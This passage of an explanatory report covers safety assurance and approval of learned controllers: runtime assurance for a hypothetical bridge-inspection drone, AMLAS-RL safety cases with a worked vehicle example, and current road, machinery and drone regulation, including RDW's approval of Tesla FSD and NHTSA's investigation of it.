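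If the fallback backs away to 2.51 m and returns control, the policy may fly straight back to 2.49 m, and the two controllers could alternate several times a second. F3269 calls this *chattering* and advises designers to prevent it. For example, the bridge drone could return control only beyond 3 m and end the flight after three interventions. Switching can also create hazards that neither controller would cause alone. A fallback that retreats from one pier may back into another, and abrupt braking can tilt the drone and point its rangefinder away from the bridge. F3269 requires designers to rule out harmful transients during a switch.

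Stopping is a good fallback for a drone that can hover, but a fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air, and a car that stops in a motorway lane may cause a crash. F3269 allows a human to take over as the fallback, but people react slowly. If the bridge drone's pilot needs 1.5 seconds to react, the trigger distance increases to 3.8 m, so the drone can no longer come within the 3.5 m that its inspection task requires.

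### Whether the network still needs certifying

Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues worked on the standard's revision and explain the reasoning behind it in *ASTM F3269*. They warn that people easily mistake runtime assurance for a way to certify complex flight controllers. Runtime assurance instead makes the operation safe by limiting a controller that remains uncertified. The monitor, switch and fallback then need the same assurance level that the controller would have needed. If a failure of the bridge drone's policy could be catastrophic, those components would have to meet Level A.

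How much evidence the policy still needs depends on how much the safety argument relies on it. For the invented drone, assuming a perfect fallback and at most one hazard per flight, the developer could meet the target in any of these ways:

| Highest assumed share of flights with a hazard | Highest permitted miss rate | Clean policy flights needed | Staged hazards needed, all caught |
|---|---|---|---|
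| 100% | 0.01% | 0 | 29,956 |
| 10% | 0.1% | 29 | 2,995 |
| 1% | 1% | 299 | 299 |

The first row is the only case that needs no safety evidence about the network. In that case, the developer could retrain the policy without repeating any flights for the safety claim, as long as the new policy did not create kinds of hazard that were missing from the staged tests. One of F3269's aims is to allow such upgrades with few changes to the certification. In the third row, the safety argument relies partly on the policy behaving well, so each retraining requires another 299 flights.

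Staging 29,956 hazards near a real bridge is hardly practical, but the monitor is simple enough that engineers can support much of the claim by analysis. They can calculate stopping distances, test the rangefinder on a bench and trace every line of the switching code. None of these checks is possible for the policy's 676,915 weights, which is the best reason to base the safety argument on the monitor and fallback. The policy must still be good enough to finish inspections without constant interruptions, and F3269 advises designers not to use runtime assurance to make up for a poorly designed controller.

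## Building the safety case and getting it accepted

The developer of the hypothetical bridge drone now has flight counts, staged hazard tests and braking calculations, and an assessor must decide whether together they show that the drone is acceptably safe. The developer makes that argument in a written *safety case*, which *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) defines as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment.

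A safety case consists of claims, evidence and argument. For the hypothetical drone, the main claim is that it breaches its 2 m limit at most once in 10,000 flights. The evidence is a set of flights without a hazard and a set of staged hazards that the monitor caught. The argument is that the failure rates of the policy and the monitor can be multiplied. In the earlier low-sun example, the evidence was accurate but the argument was wrong, because the same light made both the policy and the monitor fail. A reviewer who receives only test reports can easily miss such a mistake, because the reports leave out the step that contains it.

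### AMLAS-RL, stage by stage

Engineers using AMLAS build the safety case for a learned component as they develop the component. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, from the University of York, presents AMLAS-RL, which adapts the six stages of AMLAS for reinforcement learning.

| Stage | AMLAS for supervised learning | Change in AMLAS-RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Allocate safety requirements from the system to the component | None |
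| 2. Requirements | Translate them into terms such as a permitted rate of missed objects | Requirements apply to sequences of actions and overlap with those for the whole system |
| 3. Data management | Specify and collect data for training, internal tests and verification | Three plans replace the datasets |
| 4. Learning | Train candidate models and select one | The development log also records the reward function |
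| 5. Verification | Check the model independently against its requirements | The team follows the verification plan and looks for reward hacking |
| 6. Deployment | Test the whole system and log wrong outputs | The log has to cover sequences of states |

At stage 2, engineers can turn "do not hit pedestrians" into an error rate for an object detector, but not for a policy that controls the whole vehicle, because one action is rarely safe or unsafe by itself. They can still flag requirements that conflict with the task, such as avoiding a dangerous area on the shortest route, so that whoever designs the reward knows about the conflict.

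Stage 3 changes the most. AMLAS has four criteria for data: relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness. AMLAS-RL applies them to whatever generates the policy's experience, usually a simulator. For the bridge drone, relevance would mean that the simulated camera matches the real one, and accuracy that the simulated drone moves like the real one. Completeness would mean that the simulated bridges cover the declared domain, and balance that training returns to rare conditions often enough.

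The *training plan* describes the simulator, how episodes start and end, and what the developers record. The *internal test plan* describes how they will compare candidate policies. A separate team writes the *verification plan*, which the developers can't see during development. In supervised learning, hiding the test images stops developers from tuning a model to them. In reinforcement learning, the verifiers have to hide the scenarios, because a developer who knew that the drone would start 2.2 m from a white pier could train it for that case. If the policy fails and the developers learn why, the verifiers need new scenarios for the next round.

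The stages are hard to separate in practice. Developers design the reward function at stage 4, but it affects which situations the policy encounters, and therefore the balance and completeness they were supposed to settle at stage 3. The York team leaves this overlap for future work.

### A delivery vehicle that failed its targeted tests

The paper's example is a simulated wheeled vehicle that has to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle or spending long in eight unsafe zones. Its policy receives 48 range readings, 16 each for the goal, the zones and the obstacle, and sets the speeds of two wheels. The vehicle has enough energy for 250 time steps. It receives a reward for getting closer to the goal and penalties of 0.1 for each step in a zone and 10 for a collision.

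The developers trained the policy with every object placed at random and tested it in 1,000 more random layouts. The verifiers ran 500 random trials and another 250 that started 0.2 to 0.3 m from the obstacle. They also used 5,000 trials to estimate how likely the vehicle was to move from one state to another, and analysed the resulting model with the probabilistic model checker PRISM.

| | Requirement | Internal tests | Random verification | Starts near the obstacle | Model checking |
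|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal with energy left | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average steps in unsafe zones | No more than 20 on any mission | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 | 17.52 |
| Hit the obstacle | At most 10% | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

The vehicle would have passed if it had faced only random tests, but it missed two of its three requirements near the obstacle. The team recommended going back to stage 3, so the vehicle never qualified for deployment.

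The evidence for the passes is weaker than it appears in the table. With 602 successes in 1,000 trials, the true success rate could still be below 58 per cent. The limit of 20 steps applies to each mission, so an average of 15.5 does not show that the vehicle met it. The average would also be 15.5 if the vehicle spent no steps in the zones in half the missions and 31 steps there in the other half, breaking the limit each time. The shortfall near the obstacle (57.6 per cent) is weak evidence of failure, since a vehicle with a true rate of 60 per cent would do that badly about one time in four. The average of 23.48 steps does prove a failure, because at least one mission must have exceeded 20. The model checking is only partly independent evidence, because its probabilities come from more trials of the same vehicle in the same simulator.

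An assessor would also query three details in the paper. The printed formulas swap the codes for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle, so taken literally they require a collision in at least 60 per cent of missions. The reward formula subtracts a negative penalty, which would reward collisions. The reported 7.56 per cent of 1,000 trials is 75.6 collisions, which is not a whole number. These are probably writing errors, since the results make sense, but an assessor who has only the documents must ask which version the software used.

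Range sensors also make this an easy example. They cover the full circle around the vehicle and are unaffected by shadows and stains in this simulation. A camera can produce countless different pictures at the same distance, so the verification plan has to vary the light, surfaces and background as well as the starting position. The safety case also needs evidence about the rendering, lens and exposure. The York team considers its simulator a perfect match for the vehicle's surroundings, which is reasonable because the vehicle exists only in that simulator. The PRISM model would need more detail too. Its states record energy, distances and mission progress, so if a camera-based vehicle failed only in low sun, the model would average those failures with results from ordinary daylight into one moderate risk.

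### The bridge drone's case

The hypothetical drone's safety case has five claims under the main one. Safety engineers call a finding that would overturn a claim a *defeater*. Writing down the defeaters before testing makes them harder to explain away afterwards.

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | Defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| One breach in 10,000 flights means at most one rotor strike in a million | Simulated breaches, each continued until the drone hits the bridge or recovers | At most 1 breach in 100 ends in a strike | Five strikes in 100 simulated breaches |
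| The policy creates a hazard in at most 1% of flights | 368 flights without a hazard | The flights are independent and match real use | Most flights took place at a few similar bridges |
| The monitor misses at most 1% of hazards | 368 staged hazards, all caught | Staged hazards are as easy to detect as real ones | Low sun disturbs both the camera and the laser |
| The fallback always stops the drone at least 2 m away | Braking tests, traced code | Deceleration never falls below 2 m/s² | A worn battery halves the deceleration |
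| The drone stays within its declared domain | Checks before take-off, flight logs | Wind at the gauge matches wind at the pier | Logs show 11 m/s between the piers on a 7 m/s day |

A reviewer might start by asking how many bridges the 368 flights covered. If they covered six, and one bridge in 20 has white piers as in the earlier example, there is a 74 per cent chance that none of the six had white piers. The developer would need 59 bridges for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one.

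The colour can matter even if the laser catches most of the policy's errors. Suppose the policy creates a hazard on a tenth of its flights at white piers, and the monitor misses 1 per cent of these. The breach rate there is then 10 in 10,000, which is ten times the target. The average over all bridges may still meet the target because white piers are uncommon. More flights won't show whether that is acceptable to people who walk under the white bridge every day. The developer has to state in the main claim whether the target applies to each bridge or only to the average, and the assessor has to decide whether to accept that choice.

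The developer has to revisit parts of the safety case when the drone or its environment changes. A new camera or lens changes the pictures, so the developer has to repeat the 368 policy flights. The staged hazard tests remain valid if the camera change affects neither the laser nor how the policy approaches a pier. Retraining the policy also means repeating the flights, and the developer has to revisit the staged tests if the new weights create unfamiliar hazards, such as sideways approaches. The braking tests still apply after either change, unless the new camera makes the drone heavier. A steel bridge is outside the drone's declared domain of dry concrete, and the laser evidence may not hold for thin steel cables.

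After approval, the monitor's log is more informative than a count of breaches. The developer should expect only 0.1 breaches in 1,000 flights at the target rate, so a record with no breaches is weak evidence that the system meets the target. But each time the monitor steps in correctly, the policy has created a hazard, and the safety case allows about ten of those in 1,000 flights. If the log shows 20, the claim about the policy is probably wrong, because a policy with a true rate of 1 per cent would create 20 or more hazards in only about one in 300 batches of 1,000 flights. The developer should then reopen the case without waiting for a collision.

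### Standards and approval for road vehicles

Four documents shape safety cases for cars. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by faults in electrical and electronic systems, such as a camera that stops sending pictures. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as when glare hides a lorry from a working camera and the network drives on. Most failures in the bridge drone's case are of this kind. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends both standards to AI components. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, lists the subjects a safety case must address but doesn't set a pass mark for them.

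Manufacturers and assessors use these documents to judge components, complete systems and the processes behind them, but following them does not amount to government approval. None of the four has a separate procedure for reinforcement learning, so developers have to supply the missing steps, for instance from AMLAS-RL.

The main international rules date from 24 June 2026, when the UN's vehicle forum adopted its first regulation for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). UN Regulation No. 185 covers the approval of passenger vehicles, goods vehicles and some light four-wheelers with regard to their automated driving systems (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The authority therefore approves a type of vehicle and does not approve its neural network separately.

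A companion Global Technical Regulation provides a common basis for countries with different approval systems. According to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the proposal requires manufacturers to run a safety management system, test virtually, on tracks and on real roads, write a safety case, and report on their vehicles after release. UN News (2026) adds that the safety management system needs an audit and that virtual test tools must meet strict credibility criteria. Developers who rely on simulated driving will therefore also have to show that their simulator meets those criteria.

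According to the session report published by GlobalAutoRegs, a co-chair of the drafting group said the rules depend more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests. The law firm Sidley likewise notes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the rules set no single performance threshold. This approach suits learned controllers, for which nobody has a complete list of tests, but two authorities could reach different verdicts on the same safety case. To reduce that risk, a *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) would advise manufacturers and authorities on evidence. The published summaries of the rules do not mention reinforcement learning.

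### One system, an approval and an investigation

On 10 April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's FSD Supervised, which steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver watches the road. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), says FSD relies only on cameras to detect the road ahead. According to Fortune (2025), Tesla had replaced hand-written driving commands with a single neural network by the end of September 2024.

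According to RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, the authority tested the system for more than 3,000 hours on tracks and public roads and made over 1,000 test runs. It also used data from 1.8 million km driven with the system in Europe, and compared Tesla's test cars with recent Teslas without it. RDW's own data experts reviewed Tesla's statistics and checked how the company had collected its data. The published account describes no inspection of the network itself. The Next Web, in *The Netherlands becomes the first European country to approve Tesla's FSD Supervised* (2026), adds that the approval involved more than 400 requirements under UN Regulation No. 171, which covers driver assistance.

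The distance is too short to say much about serious crashes. At the human benchmark rate that Waymo uses for its own cities, ordinary drivers would have about 0.2 serious-injury crashes in 1.8 million km. By June, nearly 40,000 cars had driven about 24 million km in the Netherlands, and the same rate would give about three such crashes over that distance. RDW reports no "relevant incidents" in those 24 million km but does not define the term. Dutch roads differ from those in Waymo's cities, and these figures reflect the system and an attentive driver together.

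RDW also changed its claim from April, when it described the system as safer than other driver assistance systems, to "at least as safe" in June, which takes less evidence to support.

Six days after the approval, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group, sent RDW nine questions that could serve as a reviewer's checklist. ETSC's *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) asks, among other things, whether RDW will publish its evidence, whether it tested the system at night and in other countries, and how it assessed the risk that drivers come to trust the system too much over weeks or months. RDW replied to some criticisms in general terms in its June explanation. It keeps part of the file private because manufacturers share commercially sensitive information, so outsiders can't check the argument in full.

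ETSC also asked about an American investigation. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA investigates possible defects afterwards instead of approving such systems before sale. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes nine crashes, one fatal, in conditions such as glare and airborne dust. The agency relied on crash reports and on Tesla's material, incident analysis and public statements.

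The suspected defect is in Tesla's degradation detection system, effectively a runtime monitor that should recognise when camera visibility is poor and warn the driver. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, it gave no warning or gave one only immediately before impact. A monitor that relies on the same cameras as the controller is exposed to the common-cause failure described earlier. By Tesla's own analysis, an updated version might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA also found that limits in Tesla's data and labelling could have led to under-reporting, so an absence of reports is not reliable evidence of safety. On 18 March 2026 the agency upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, but it has not reached a final finding of a defect.

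Neither authority mentions reinforcement learning. A summary of a Tesla talk posted by Merritt lists this training method among the uses of the company's learned simulator, but this is weak evidence and does not show whether the approved European version was trained that way. RDW warns that American and European versions are not directly comparable. The case therefore shows how authorities judge a camera-based learned system, but not how they would judge a policy known to have been trained with reinforcement learning.

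It also shows how change control works in practice. RDW now requires Tesla to report monthly instead of yearly. TechCentral.ie's *Tesla's Christmas wish* reports that a European authority tests every update before release and can refuse it. *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reports that in November RDW approved changes that cut how far the car may exceed the speed limit from 50 per cent to 10 per cent. The system is now called Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe, and EU member states may vote on it on 15 December 2026, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026). If they reject it, the Dutch approval would lapse after six months, according to the Danish road authority, cited by TechCentral.ie.

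### Robots and other machinery

The EU Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. It excludes aircraft, so it would not apply to the bridge drone. It would cover a hypothetical crawling robot that uses the same policy to inspect girders. The product that needs approval is either the complete machine or a safety component sold separately.

For most machines, the manufacturer carries out the assessment, but an independent body must take part when a system with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" performs a safety function. A frozen policy came from machine learning but no longer evolves, so it is debatable whether the rule covers it. The robot's developer may be able to avoid the question by having a conventional laser stop perform the safety function. If the policy then only chooses the route, the case for involving an independent body is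 much weaker.

The regulation also requires that such machines not act outside their defined task and movement space, which is easier to show with a simple monitor than by analyzing a network's 676,915 weights. Anyone who modifies a machine in a way the manufacturer did not foresee, creating a hazard that requires new protective measures, takes on the manufacturer's duties. This could include an operator who retrains the robot's policy.

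The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and monitoring after sale. The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 and, for AI built into regulated products, to 2 August 2028. Manufacturers have to check whether the duties apply to their machine directly or through the machinery rules. Neither the AI Act nor the machinery rules have separate requirements for reinforcement learning. The Commission's 2021 draft of the Act listed it by name among the techniques covered, but the adopted version defines AI systems by what they do.

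### Inspection drones

For drones, the authority often approves the operation and examines the drone itself much less closely. In Europe, an operator whose flights go beyond the basic rules usually applies to the national aviation authority with a Specific Operations Risk Assessment, or SORA. The operator uses the drone's size, its speed and the number of people below to score the risk to people on the ground, then separately scores the chance of meeting other aircraft. The two scores together give a level from I to VI, and higher levels require more safety measures and stronger evidence for them.

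Suppose the invented drone is less than 1 m across, cannot exceed 25 m/s, and flies where about 300 people live per square kilometre and other aircraft are rare. Under SORA 2.5, its ground risk class is 4 and the operation is at level III. If the operator closes off the ground below, the class falls to 1 and the level to II, even though the policy is the same. EASA examines the drone's design at level IV, and at levels V and VI the drone needs a type certificate.

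An operator may therefore get permission to fly an opaque policy without much evidence about it, because a failure would hurt nobody. That is a sensible way to regulate risk to the public, but the scores do not include damage to the bridge, so its owner may want the complete safety case even when the authority does not. SORA makes no special provision for reinforcement learning.

In the United States, most commercial drones under 55 pounds (25 kg) must stay within the pilot's sight unless the FAA grants an individual waiver. The proposed Part 108 would allow routine flights beyond the pilot's sight, below 400 feet and with drones of up to 1,320 pounds (about 600 kg), according to AIN's *FAA's BVLOS Overhaul Approaches Finish Line* (2026). National Law Review's *Drone Farms and Sky Rights* explains that the organisation running the flights would hold the authorisation and take responsibility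 for safety management, maintenance and oversight. The drone would also need a manufacturer's declaration, accepted by the FAA, that it meets agreed standards. The proposal creates no separate route for controllers trained by reinforcement learning.

The FAA published the proposal in August 2025 and reopened it for comments in January 2026. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the final rule was still under federal review on 3 December 2026, with a deadline that month. Until the rule takes effect, an American operator needs a waiver to fly the bridge drone out of sight behind a pier.
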